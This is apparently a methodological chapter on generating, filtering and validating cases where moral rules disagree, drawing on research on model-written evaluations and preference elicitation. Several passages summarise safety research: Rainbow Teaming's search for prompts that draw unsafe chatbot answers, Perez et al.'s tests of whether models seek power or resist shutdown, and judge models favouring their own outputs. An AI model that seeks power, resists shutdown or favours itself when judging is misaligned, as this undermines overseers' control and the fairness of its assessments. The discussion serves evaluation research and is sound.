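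Rejecting cases that closely resemble earlier ones doesn't necessarily make a collection more diverse. *QD-Rec* (2026) describes a search for varied recommendations in which a model compared each proposal with the most similar ones already in the collection and added it if it was new. The collection kept growing, but its measured diversity changed little after about 100 evaluations, probably because later entries were distinct ideas within the area it already covered. Similarly, in the promise search, a case about a flooded kitchen may differ from every earlier emergency but still belong to a type of case the collection already includes.

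### Keeping the best case in each cell

Quality-diversity search combines a grid with repeated improvement. Instead of looking for the best case overall, it looks for the best case in each cell. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, adapted an older algorithm of this kind, MAP-Elites, to find requests that make a chatbot give unsafe answers. Their main grid had ten types of risk and ten styles of request. Applied to moral cases, the procedure would work like this:

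1. Put some initial cases in the grid.
2. Pick one of them at random and choose a different cell as the target, favouring cells that are empty or have weak cases.
3. Ask a language model to rewrite the case so that it fits the target cell.
4. Discard the new case if it is too similar to the one it came from.
5. Otherwise, have a judge compare it with the case already in the target cell, and keep the better one.

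For example, you could start with the injured stranger and choose the cell for a colleague, a release and no serious harm. The rewrite might describe a colleague who no longer needs the lift you promised her. Emergency cases cannot take over this cell, however good they are, as long as someone checks that each new case belongs where the search puts it. The check is needed because a rewrite can easily keep the emergency and only add a colleague.

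The fourth step matters because one successful prompt can fit several cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues left it out, the share of their prompts that succeeded rose from 92% to 99%. But self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the prompts share, also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79. Choosing by success rate alone would therefore have favored the more repetitive collection.

Rewriting earlier cases seems to help fill neglected cells. In a harmless version of the experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues looked for trivia questions that a small model answered wrongly, and sorted them into a grid by topic, question word and length. Rewriting earlier questions filled 97% of the cells, while writing each question from scratch filled 90%. The rewritten questions also made the model answer wrongly more often and shared fewer phrases with one another.

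*DéjàQ* (2026) uses the same family of methods to produce training problems that are hard but solvable. It rewrites a problem, then assigns the new version to a cell based on its features. For moral cases, this order avoids labelling a case by what the generator intended, though the model that assigns the labels can make mistakes. It also means the generator can't aim for an empty cell.

### Choosing cases that are far apart

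If you already have a large collection, you can select a smaller, varied set from it. Zhang and colleagues did this with weighted *k*-center selection, which chooses *k* cases that are far apart in embedding space and favors those with high disagreement scores. Finding the best set would take too long for a large collection, so they used a fast algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor of two of the optimum.

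A simple version works as follows. Start with the case that has the highest disagreement score. For each remaining case, multiply its score by its distance to the nearest case already chosen, and add the case with the largest product. Repeat until you have *k* cases. Here are five cases with invented scores, placed along a line instead of in the hundreds of dimensions of a real embedding:

| Case | Position | Disagreement score | Product after the first choice | Product after the second choice |
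|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured stranger | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Injured cyclist | 1 | 1.0 | chosen first | – |
| Friend cancels lunch | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |
| Friend cancels dinner | 7 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Dead man's piano | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 | chosen second |

The third choice is the cancelled dinner. With the piano in the set, the lunch is 4 units from the nearest case already chosen and the dinner is only 3, but the dinner's higher disagreement score outweighs the difference. The final set has one injury, one promise to the dead and one release. Taking the three cases with the highest disagreement scores would have given you two injuries and left out the piano.

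Embeddings also reflect wording and setting, which is the weakness of this method. Schaeffer and colleagues found that similarity is only a modest guide to whether two answers express the same idea. "She says you need not come" and "she says you must come" may have similar embeddings, even though the difference between them determines what rule A implies. It is safer to group the cases by reason first, then use *k*-center selection within each group to vary the settings.

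*YourBench* (2025) describes a system for generating test questions from documents. The system groups questions with a similarity above 0.9, keeps one from each group, and weights it in proportion to the group's size. This makes sense if frequent questions indicate what is important in a document. In a search for cases on which moral rules disagree, a large group mostly reflects the generator's tendency to repeat a story, so it should not get extra weight.

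### Estimating what the generator has yet to write

Suppose you have generated 500 divergent cases and sorted them by reason into 60 kinds, 15 of which appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of cases:

15 / 500 = 0.03, or 3%

If you removed one of the 500 cases at random, there would be a 15 in 500 chance, or 3%, that it was the only one of its kind. Comparing the 501st case with the first 500 is nearly the same as comparing the removed case with the other 499, so its chance of being a new kind should also be about 3%. At that rate, you would expect to generate about 33 more cases before finding another kind. The 3% estimate depends on only 15 kinds, so it could easily be off by a percentage point or two.

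You also can't tell from it how many kinds are missing, because that 3% could consist of one kind or fifty. The statistician Anne Chao's formula gives an approximate minimum, *f*₁² / (2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. If 15 kinds appear once and 10 appear twice, the minimum is 225 / 20, or about 11 more kinds.

Both calculations assume the cases are independent draws from the same prompt, so they don't apply to a set selected for variety or to cases written with instructions to avoid earlier ones. The result also depends on how finely you divide the cases into kinds. If you counted every change of name as a new kind, all 500 cases would be unique and the estimate would be 100%.

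The estimate's main limit is that it covers only the kinds of case the generator tends to produce, not all the kinds that are possible. The convergence test by Dong and colleagues has the same limit. Kafka's own ending did not appear in 100 generated continuations, and counting the kinds of ending that did appear could not have revealed that it was possible. Refusals also keep possible cases out of the sample. Zhang and colleagues report that their collection contains too few cases about real biological and chemical risks because safety measures blocked many requests to write them.

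A low estimate is therefore a reason to change the prompt or the grid. You can also check whether the collection includes the cases you already know. If 500 cases include nothing like the promise to the dead man, the generator is missing at least one important kind of case, even if the estimate is high.

### Diversity and validity

A more varied set of cases can also contain more bad ones. For *YourBench*, annotators checked about 2,000 questions written by 26 models, with three ratings for each question. They judged about 85% valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the source document. o3 mini had the highest validity the paper reports, 96%, but its questions were often routine and covered a narrow range. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.93 for diversity, but its validity was somewhat lower. DeepSeek V3 did well on both measures, so the trade-off doesn't always hold.

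These models are now old, and a question about a document is easier to check than a moral case, so the scores themselves are little help in choosing a generator. But Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. When they asked for unusual metaphors, the share of answers that a model could not assign to a single idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%.

Selecting for diversity can raise the share of incoherent cases, because these are often unlike all the others. Suppose 475 of your 500 cases are sound and fall into 60 kinds, while the other 25 are each incoherent in a different way. If you select one case of each apparent kind, you get 85 cases, and the incoherent share rises from 5% to 29%. The 25 also look like kinds seen only once, which raises the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will be a new kind from about 3% to 8%. Removing incoherent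 cases before selecting for variety or estimating what is missing avoids both problems.

You can compare two generators by counting how many different valid reasons for disagreement each one finds in the same number of attempts. If you can reliably recognise the invalid cases, a generator that produces 80 valid cases covering 30 reasons in 100 attempts is more useful than one that produces 96 valid cases covering 8 reasons.

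## Checking that cases are valid and free of the generator's bias

To count valid cases, you first have to decide what makes a case valid. In a search for disagreements, a case should pass four tests:

- Possibility: the situation could occur.
- Completeness: the case includes every fact that each rule needs to reach a verdict.
- Relevance: the verdicts differ because the rules differ.
- Neutrality: the wording does not push the reader towards one verdict.

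In case 2, you are on your way to lunch with a friend when you find an injured stranger who will get much worse without your help, and you cannot reach your friend. Each version in the table fails one of the tests.

| Test | Failing version | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | The stranger will die within five minutes unless you drive him to a hospital an hour away. | The drive cannot save him. | Put the hospital five minutes away and give him an hour. |
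| Completeness | On the way to lunch you find an injured stranger. | Rule B depends on how badly he is hurt and whether you can help. | Add that he will get much worse without your help. |
| Relevance | You promised to come to lunch "unless there is an emergency". On the way you find the injured stranger. | Missing lunch no longer breaks the promise. | Make the promise unconditional. |
| Neutrality | On the way to another dull lunch with your demanding friend, you find a gentle old man bleeding in the snow. | The adjectives favour helping him. | Go back to "a friend" and "an injured stranger". |

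The possibility test excludes contradictory cases but allows unlikely ones. Ross's case passes because two men dying alone together is unusual but possible. In the failing version above, rule B permits missing lunch if you believe the drive would save the stranger, and forbids it if you believe he would die on the way.

A case can be complete even if a rule doesn't settle it, because no added fact would bring missing lunch under "do not lie".

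A promise with an exception for emergencies is the hardest of these faults to notice. Someone who stays away to deal with an emergency keeps this promise, so neither rule forbids staying away. A judge that overlooks the exception will record "forbidden" under rule A and "permitted" under rule B, which looks like the usual disagreement.

Loaded wording doesn't change the correct verdicts, since rule A still forbids you to miss lunch with the demanding friend. But it can later lead people to reject rule A because they feel sorry for the old man. It can also sway judge models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Shaw and others in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in situations with little ambiguity.

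You can automate some of the checking. In *EDGEGEN*, each generated task for a customer-service agent must pass two checks. One runs database queries to confirm the facts behind the task, such as that a reservation exists. The other tests whether the agent could give the expected response with its tools. The system discards any task that fails either check and starts again. The customer in a task may make a false claim, as long as the database contains the truth. Similarly, a person in a moral case may wrongly believe that his friend released him, as long as the case states that she didn't.

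There is no database to check moral cases against, but a model can list the facts in a case and look for contradictions and gaps. Even with a database, these checks do not guarantee that the rules and expected responses are correct, so they cannot replace the relevance test.

### The first model-written evaluations

Researchers learned about many of these faults from tests for language models. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) includes about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 topics, such as whether a model seeks power or wants to avoid being shut down. People wrote about a third of these questions and language models wrote the rest. For each topic, the researchers described the tendency they wanted to measure and gave the generator some examples. One model call produced a question, another labeled the answer that showed the tendency,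 and crowd workers spot-checked the results.

These precautions didn't keep serious faults out of the published data. In *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024), participants in a research training programme reviewed the published questions and found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were entirely inverted, so an answer that turned down power counted as seeking it. Some answers came with hints, such as "(DON'T PICK THIS)". Some questions appeared more than ten times, and some records contained answers but no question.

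The reviewers also found that Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the questions written by people and 88% of those written by models. They conclude that the two sets, which should measure the same thing, would give opposite results. But they don't say whether they corrected the inverted key before making this comparison. If they didn't, the 88% would really be 12%, and the gap would fall from 63 points to 13.

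The gaps fell to 2 or 3 points when a newer model wrote new questions on the topics that people had chosen. The new questions also had new answer keys, so this result doesn't show what caused the original gaps. But inverted keys can't be the whole explanation, because the differences were statistically significant for 14 of the 16 topics.

Questions written by people were not a reliable standard either. A model judge gave them an average quality score of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones. However, its instructions called for a score of 3 when the answer key was wrong. If the 16 topics were of equal size and the judge had caught both inverted keys, the other 14 topics would need to average about 8.8 for the model-written questions to score 8.1 overall. That is possible, but the judge may have missed some of the errors.

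More recent work raises similar doubts about other tests. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. Zhu and Lazar examined MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers wrote the scoring criteria. They found that 44% of the sets of criteria did not meet the benchmark's own generality requirement, and that rewriting those sets raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

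### What researchers do differently now

The 2024 reviewers had the generator explain what each question would test before writing it, and asked for 40 questions at a time to reduce repetition. A model judge then scored every question, and the reviewers discarded any that scored below 7.

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that generates whole conversations to test for a chosen behaviour. To check the judge, the model that scores these conversations, they scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and agreed with people most often about the clearest examples. They had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped those two models.

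The judge used by Gupta and colleagues can also rate how unrealistic or invalid each conversation is, so that users can remove the worst ones. In one test, removing them slightly raised the measured rate of the behaviour. Because filtering can change the result, figures from before and after are worth reporting. Gupta and colleagues also ask users to publish the settings that produced a set of tests along with the results. In a search for cases where moral rules disagree, these settings would include the generator, its prompt and examples, the judge, and the reasons for rejecting cases.

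Each case in a set can pass all four tests even if the set as a whole is biased. For example, cases about doctors who break promises may each be valid, but a set in which every promise-breaker is a doctor is a poor basis for a general rule about promises.

### Bias in topics and settings

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their generators wrote in different styles and favoured different topics, so they divided the work about equally between Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. This spreads the bias without removing it, and two of the three generators came from the same company. They do not report which topics each model favoured or whether the models' cases produced disagreement at different rates. If you record which generator wrote each case, you can check both later.

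The generator's refusals also leave gaps, which are harder to notice. Only about 9% of the planned requests in that study were missing, but they were concentrated in biological and chemical risks. Two rules that differ mainly on dangerous information could seem to agree on almost every case in such a collection. Counting refusals by topic would reveal the problem, and people could then write the missing cases themselves.

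Generators also tend to reuse the same kinds of characters. In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write 514 moral scenarios in Chinese, each based on a word for something immoral. They checked the scenarios by hand, kept 472, and noticed that certain occupations kept recurring. A character's occupation can affect readers' judgements because people expect different things of different occupations. If a nurse leaves lunch to help the stranger, readers may approve because of a nurse's duties, which none of the three promise rules mentions.

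### Bias in framing

A generator may also describe one side more sympathetically. If it tends to favour helping people over keeping promises, its cases might present the person in need as a young mother with a name and a history, and the person waiting for lunch as just "an acquaintance". Readers would then reject rule A more often than if both people were described with equal sympathy.

Gupta and colleagues had several models write questions about politics, classified the slant of each question, and found that the choice of generator affects slant. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more often than any other model's. Giving a generator access to web search made its questions more neutral, and including slanted examples in the prompt produced slanted questions on both sides. More reasoning made little difference. These results are a good reason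 to check the examples in your own prompt, but they don't show that a model writes more sympathetically about the side it agrees with.

One precaution is to have the generator list only the facts of a case and have a model from another family turn them into a story, with the same amount of detail about each person. Another is to ask readers which verdict they think the writer wanted. If nearly all of them give the same answer, the wording probably needs repair, even if nobody can point to a loaded word.

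### Judges and text from their own family

A judge may be more lenient towards cases written by a model from its own family. The 2024 reviewers used an OpenAI model to grade questions written by Claude models, citing research by Panickssery and others which found that models tend to favour their own writing when they grade it.

Gupta and colleagues measured a related tendency by asking 16 models to choose the best of several options, one of which supposedly came from the model itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias of the four Claude models that they compared most closely. When Claude Sonnet 4 had more room to reason, its bias fell, mainly because it noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. Claude Opus 4.1 designed the tests and scored the answers knowing which model had written them, so the measurements may contain some of the same bias.

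This experiment on labels is a reason to remove model names before judging, but it doesn't show that a judge favours unlabelled text from its own family.

Two other comparisons show no clear sign of favouritism. When Zhang and colleagues had three models check replies from OpenAI's models, OpenAI's o3 flagged nearly as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Favouritism towards OpenAI's models might have produced a larger difference. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged more, but it may be stricter in general. In 2025 Anthropic used a Claude-based agent to test OpenAI's models in thousands of simulated conversations, and assessed them using Claude-written summaries and manual review. On most of the evaluations, o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's best public models. Neither study repeated the whole procedure with generators and judges from different families, which would be the best way to test for favouritism.

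### Crossing generators with judges

You can make that comparison by giving every judge the cases from every generator. Suppose generators from families X and Y each write 1,000 cases for the same two rules, using the same prompt. A judge from each family then reads all 2,000 cases without being told which generator wrote each one. The table gives invented yields, where the yield is the share of cases that a judge passes as valid and records as a conflict.

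| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cases by generator X | 14% | 9% |
| Cases by generator Y | 6% | 9% |

Judge X's yield is 5 points higher than judge Y's on generator X's cases and 3 points lower on generator Y's, a difference of 5 − (−3) = 8 points between the two gaps. Each judge finds relatively more conflicts in the cases from its own family. Judge X being quicker to record conflicts could not explain this alone, because it would then have the higher yield on both sets of cases.

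With 1,000 cases per generator, chance is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the standard error of that 8-point figure is about 1.8 points, even if you ignore that both judges read the same cases. With only 100 cases per generator, it would be nearly 6 points, and chance could plausibly explain the pattern.

You can't tell from the table which judge is right. Judge X may be overlooking faults in generator X's cases, or both may misread "serious harm" in the same way. Judge X may also understand these cases better than judge Y does. At least 50 of generator X's cases are conflicts for judge X but not for judge Y, so a person should check those first. If most turn out to be false divergences, you can use judge Y for generator X's cases.

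### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two cases that differ in only one fact. If you know how that fact affects each rule, you know which verdicts should change. *CornerCase* applies the same idea to network protocols. Mail servers must accept the address "postmaster", so one test uses that address and another uses "postmaste".

The next table starts from the injured stranger and changes one thing at a time.

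| Change | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Your friend told you an hour ago that you need not come | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| An ambulance crew is already treating the stranger and needs no help | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| The stranger's name is Ahmed instead of Peter | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| The injured person is your friend, and you had promised to have lunch with the stranger | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

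The release should change only the verdict under rule A, and the ambulance crew should change only the verdicts under B and C. If the judge's verdict under B changes when your friend releases you, the judge has used a fact that is irrelevant under B. Changing the name or swapping the roles should have no effect, because none of the rules mentions names or friendship.

Liu and colleagues wrote a male and a female version of each of their scenarios. Depending on the model, 87% to 96% of choices were the same in both versions. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Repeating the identical case and comparing the two rates of change would help show how many are.

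People's verdicts may reasonably change when you swap the roles. Someone who would leave lunch for an injured friend but not for an injured stranger may think that we owe more to friends. That would be a reason to add a rule to the list, whereas a verdict that changed with the person's name would suggest prejudice.

Changing exactly one fact in a story is harder than it looks. If you add "your friend texts you that you need not come" to case 2, readers will wonder why you can't reply, because the story also says that you can't reach her. The release in the table therefore came an hour earlier. Generators also often change other details. Gupta and colleagues warn that their tool can't guarantee that two tests differ by exactly one word. Editing one sentence by hand is safer, as is having a program reject any pair that differs in more than one sentence.

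### Real cases and human review

Comparing generated cases with real ones can show you what the generator leaves out. If letters to an advice column are full of promises between parents and children, but your generated cases are all about friends and colleagues, you can ask for more cases about families. You can also test whether a simple program can tell the two collections apart, using equal numbers of each so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the 2024 review, such a program separated human-written from model-written questions with 99% accuracy, which fell to 70% after the reviewers regenerated the model-written ones.

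A program may distinguish real letters from generated cases only because the real ones contain spelling mistakes, so you still have to find out what it relies on. Real letters also have their own bias, since the writer usually tells only one side. A neutral summary makes the comparison fairer.

People should also read a random sample of the cases you have kept. They should not know which model wrote a case, its intended verdict or the judge's decision. They can check whether each case is possible and neutral before seeing the rules, and then use the rules to check whether it is complete and relevant.

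If 10 of 100 sampled cases fail, the best estimate of the failure rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from roughly 5% to 18%. The lower end is 4.9% because at that true rate a sample of 100 would contain 10 or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is 17.6% because at that rate it would contain 10 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For a set of 2,000 kept cases, the interval corresponds to about 100 to 350 faulty ones.

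If 40 of 400 cases fail, the interval narrows to roughly 7% to 13%. Reading four times as many cases only halves the uncertainty, so it is often better to fix the most common fault after the first 100 cases and then draw a new sample. A random sample may also contain very few cases of a rare kind, such as promises to the dead, so those need a separate check.

Reviewers also miss faults, and you can measure how often by adding 20 cases with known faults, like those in the first table. If the reviewers catch 16 of the 20, they find about 80% of the faults, so an observed failure rate of 10% suggests a true rate of about 12.5%. This estimate assumes that the planted faults are as easy to spot as the others and that the reviewers reject no sound cases.

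### Sorting disagreements by cause

Each recorded disagreement comes from the rules, the judge or the case.

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rule A forbids missing lunch because nobody released you, and rule B permits it because of the injury. | Keep the case. |
| Judge | The judge permits missing lunch under rule A because your friend "would understand". | Correct the verdict and compare again. |
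| Case | The promise includes an exception for emergencies. | Repair the case and judge it again. |

The best first step is to check the case for contradictions, because a contradictory story may have no correct verdict. If the case is sound, a person applies each rule to it without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the person reaches the same two conflicting verdicts, the rules are the cause of the disagreement. If two careful people apply one rule differently, the rule's author needs to define a term before the case can count as a disagreement between the rules.

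A model can do the first sorting when there are too many disagreements to read. *CornerCase* tested SMTP, a protocol for sending email, and found 526 tests on which mail servers behaved differently. A language model's scores narrowed these to 84 that seemed likely to matter. Each test was already labelled with the rule it came from and whether its input was just inside or just outside that rule, and grouping by these labels left 54 to examine. The researchers reported 42 bugs across five protocols, 26 of which developers had acknowledged. The researchers also rejected some high-scoring differences because the servers had made different but legitimate design choices, or because the specification allowed more than one behaviour.

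For moral cases, you can label each disagreement with the clause it depends on, such as release or serious harm. You can then ask a model for the likely cause of the disagreement and the sentence in the case or rule that supports its answer. A person can check that sentence quickly and read the most promising case under each label first.

The model doing the sorting may share the judge's mistakes. If both classify a missed train as serious harm, the model will attribute to the rules a disagreement that the judge caused. It may also reject a real disagreement as a faulty case because the story is unusual, which could easily happen with the promise to the dying man. As with judges, using a model from another family helps only partly.

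The low-scoring cases need checking too. In the SMTP tests, 442 differences fell below the threshold, and the researchers do not report how many of them were real bugs. If a random sample of 100 from a set that size contains no real disagreements, the whole set could still contain about a dozen. Finding some in the sample would be a reason to lower the threshold and examine what the model got wrong about them.

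## Choosing between rules, or revising them, with the cases found

Each case that remains after you remove the false divergences proves that two rules differ, but not which rule is right. For example, rule C permits breaking the promise to the dead man and rule B forbids it, and you could generate a thousand similar cases without learning which verdict to accept.

Choosing between rules, or revising them, takes a verdict from outside the search, and where you get it depends on what you want the rule for. If you want the rule closest to your own view, you need your own judgment after you have understood the case and had time to reflect. If you want to know what an existing rule means, you need to ask its author or a court. If you want a rule that describes a trained model, you need to see what the model does. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. For instance, if a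 survey showed that most people would keep the promise to the dead man, Rule B would describe their view better than Rule C does, but a defender of Rule C could still reply that most people are wrong.

### Controversial stimuli

Scientists who study vision compare theories in a similar way. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) tested neural networks as models of how people recognise objects. Ordinary images do little to distinguish such networks. Networks trained to read handwritten digits all read ordinary digits almost perfectly, so they nearly always agree, even if some of them rely on features that people never use. A network might, for example, tell pets from wild animals by the type of camera used, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. On ordinary photographs, it would seem to recognise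 animals the way people do.

The researchers therefore built images to divide the networks. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step until, say, network A detected a 7 and network B a 3. If *p* is the probability that a network gives to a digit being present, the score for such an image is

min { *p*_A(7), 1 − *p*_A(3), *p*_B(3), 1 − *p*_B(7) }

The score is high only if all four numbers are high, so a single weak verdict lowers it. The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75.

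Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. Their ratings of a controversial image cannot match both networks, so they must contradict at least one. They often contradicted both, because many of the images looked like meaningless patterns to people. The network that best predicted the ratings works by inferring which digit could have produced the image. But other people's average ratings predicted a person's ratings better than this network did, so none of the nine candidates fully explained human judgment. On the ordinary digits alone, this network did worse than some of the others, which is a good reason to keep some ordinary cases in the test.

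Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of test directly in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*. They used six networks with the same design but different training to predict how dissimilar two faces would look to people. Three groups of 30 people each judged one set of faces: random pairs, pairs spaced evenly from identical to very different, or pairs chosen to divide the networks. On the first two sets, no network was significantly better than all the others. On the third, one network beat the other five, and did so again on a second set built the same way.

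The winner had learned from faces made by the same program that produced the test faces, which may have helped it. A moral rule could gain a similar advantage if the model that proposed it also wrote the cases.

### Choosing the next case

Few people will judge 500 cases carefully, so it matters which ones you ask about first. One method is to pick the case with the highest *expected information gain*, which is how much you expect the answer to reduce your uncertainty about the rules. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, define it in a way that amounts to

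EIG(*q*) = H(θ) − Σ *P*(*y* | *q*) H(θ | *y*, *q*)

Here *q* is the case, *y* is a possible answer, θ is the rule the person holds, and H is the entropy used earlier to score disagreement. The sum is the average uncertainty left after the answer.

Suppose rules A, B and C are equally likely. Only rule A forbids missing lunch in the case of the injured stranger, so, as before, the case yields 0.918 bits if people always answer as their rule implies. Now suppose they give the wrong answer 10% of the time.

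| Answer | Chance of this answer | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 63% | 5% | 47% | 47% | 1.245 bits |
| Forbidden | 37% | 82% | 9% | 9% | 0.866 bits |

The first row comes from multiplying each rule's starting probability of 1/3 by the chance that someone who holds the rule would answer "permitted", which is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B and C. The products add up to 0.633, the overall chance of a "permitted" answer, and dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities. The uncertainty falls from log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, to an average of 1.106 bits. The case therefore yields about 0.48 bits, roughly half of what it would yield with perfect answers.

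Suppose the person answers "permitted". Asking about the same case again would yield only 0.12 bits, because a second answer mainly checks for a mistake in the first. Asking about the promise to the dead man would yield 0.53 bits, because that case separates rule B from rule C, so it is the better case to ask about next. If the person would keep that promise, the probability of rule B rises to 82%.

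Handa and colleagues used this calculation to learn which news articles people prefer. A language model first lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science. A program then picks the most informative pair of options, and the language model turns the pair into a question. These questions revealed people's preferences better than comparisons the language model chose itself. For moral rules, the calculation could similarly choose a combination of facts (no release, no serious harm, more good), and a language model could write a story to fit them.

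### When people's answers are unreliable

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) question three of the calculation's assumptions: that people's moral judgments are stable, that one of the hypotheses under consideration is right, and that answers contain little noise.

A study by Boerstler and others asked people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 choices a day over ten sessions, and many of them gave considerably different weights to features such as years on the waiting list from one session to another. Six of the choices came up in every session. On some of these, people departed from their own usual answer 10% to 18% of the time, and they seemed to vary more on choices they found difficult. Cases on which moral rules disagree may well be difficult. With an error rate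 of 18%, the case of the injured stranger would yield only 0.29 bits of information.

To see how much this matters, Keswani and colleagues simulated people comparing pairs of options in up to 50 questions. They tested two methods of selecting questions against random selection. The table compares the better method, which is Bayesian, with random selection.

| Problem | Selected questions compared with random ones |
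|---|---|
| The person's views change, and each option has 5 features | usually better again within about 20 questions |
| Views change after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 features | often no better, and sometimes worse |
| The person decides by if–then rules, but the program assumes a weighted sum | slightly better with many features, no better or worse with few |
| The person makes mistakes, mostly when the options are nearly equal | better |
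| The weights themselves vary from one question to the next | almost no advantage |

Selected questions can do worse than random ones because each selection depends on the person's earlier answers. If those answers no longer reflect the person's view, the program keeps selecting questions about the wrong things.

These results come from simulated people. The program also had to learn a weight for every feature, which is harder than choosing among three written rules. But a list of three rules is much more likely to leave out the right answer than the set of all possible weightings, so the second assumption is probably the most dangerous one here.

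Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to early answers and considering a wider range of hypotheses. They add that most such fixes require knowing in advance which problem you have. If the list of rules is short, three precautions help even when you don't know this.

First, researchers can repeat some cases, preferably a few days apart so that people don't just remember their answers. If mistakes are independent and happen 10% of the time, two answers to the same case will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Researchers can therefore work backwards from how often the answers differ to the error rate that the calculation needs. As with judge models, repeats won't reveal a mistake that a person makes every time.

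Second, it helps to include random cases, because the rules may all be wrong about a case on which they agree. Suppose a robber makes you promise at gunpoint to bring him £50 tomorrow. He needs the money slightly more than you do, and no harm will follow if you stay away. Rules A, B and C all forbid breaking the promise, because nobody has released you from it, breaking it would not prevent serious harm, and keeping it does slightly more good. Yet most people would surely permit breaking it. A search for disagreements among the three rules would discard this case. A random sample might include it, and would also show how often the leading rule matches people's verdicts in general.

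Third, the choice between rules should allow for the possibility that none of them is right. Suppose someone answers "permitted" both for the injured stranger and for the lunch from which your friend released you. Each of the three rules agrees with one of these answers and disagrees with the other. With a 10% error rate, the calculation gives each rule a probability of one third, the same as before you asked.

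We can add a fourth option, "none of these rules", with a starting probability of 10%, and assume that it makes either answer equally likely. Its probability rises to 24% after the two answers. If the person answers the same way about another emergency and another release, it rises to 46%, and after a third such pair it is 70%. By then the list clearly needs another rule, such as the merged version of A and B with both exceptions.

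It is also better to do the calculation separately for each person, because if half the participants hold rule A and half hold rule B, their pooled answers will look like those of one very unreliable person.

### Two systems that put generated cases to people

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their answers to new questions, an approach they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). One of the three interview subjects was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. In one version of the interview, GPT-4 wrote cases for people to judge, and in the others it asked yes-or-no or open-ended questions.

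Letting people answer in their own words brought out details that a plain "permitted" would have left out, such as whether motive mattered. In one case, someone who can't find work steals a loaf from a large company to feed their family. The participant accepted this but added that stealing it to get back at the company would be a problem.

The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and subject. On the bread question, predictions based on the interviews were better than predictions made with no information about the person. They were not significantly better than predictions based on a short paragraph in which people described their own views, although a modest advantage could easily go undetected in groups this small. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing the paragraph.

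The other subjects were news articles and the format of email addresses. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A concrete case can reveal that someone has misstated their own rule.

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could imitate the participants. It imitated them well on news and email addresses, but not on the moral question. Models can write and filter the cases, but this result is a reason not to use them in place of the people whose judgment you want.

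Botender is a more recent system, for groups that write a rule together. Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026), in *Botender*, built it for communities on the chat platform Discord, whose members use it to design a bot. Each of the bot's tasks has a trigger, which describes when to act, and an action, both in plain English. Botender looks for cases that expose three common faults in such instructions: ambiguous phrases, wording that is too narrow, and harmful effects on the community. For each fault, it works as follows:

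1. A language model finds a suspect phrase, such as "inappropriate language".
2. A second model writes a message that might expose the problem.
3. The bot replies to the message.
4. A third model checks whether the reply really shows the fault.

A final model picks the five most useful cases. Members vote on whether the bot's reply in each case is good or bad, and can then edit the instruction. Before anyone saves an edit, Botender reruns all the saved cases so people can see whether fixing one has spoiled another. Rerunning cases is just as useful for moral rules. If you add an exception to rule A for promises made at gunpoint, it would show whether the rule still forbids breaking the promise to the dead man.

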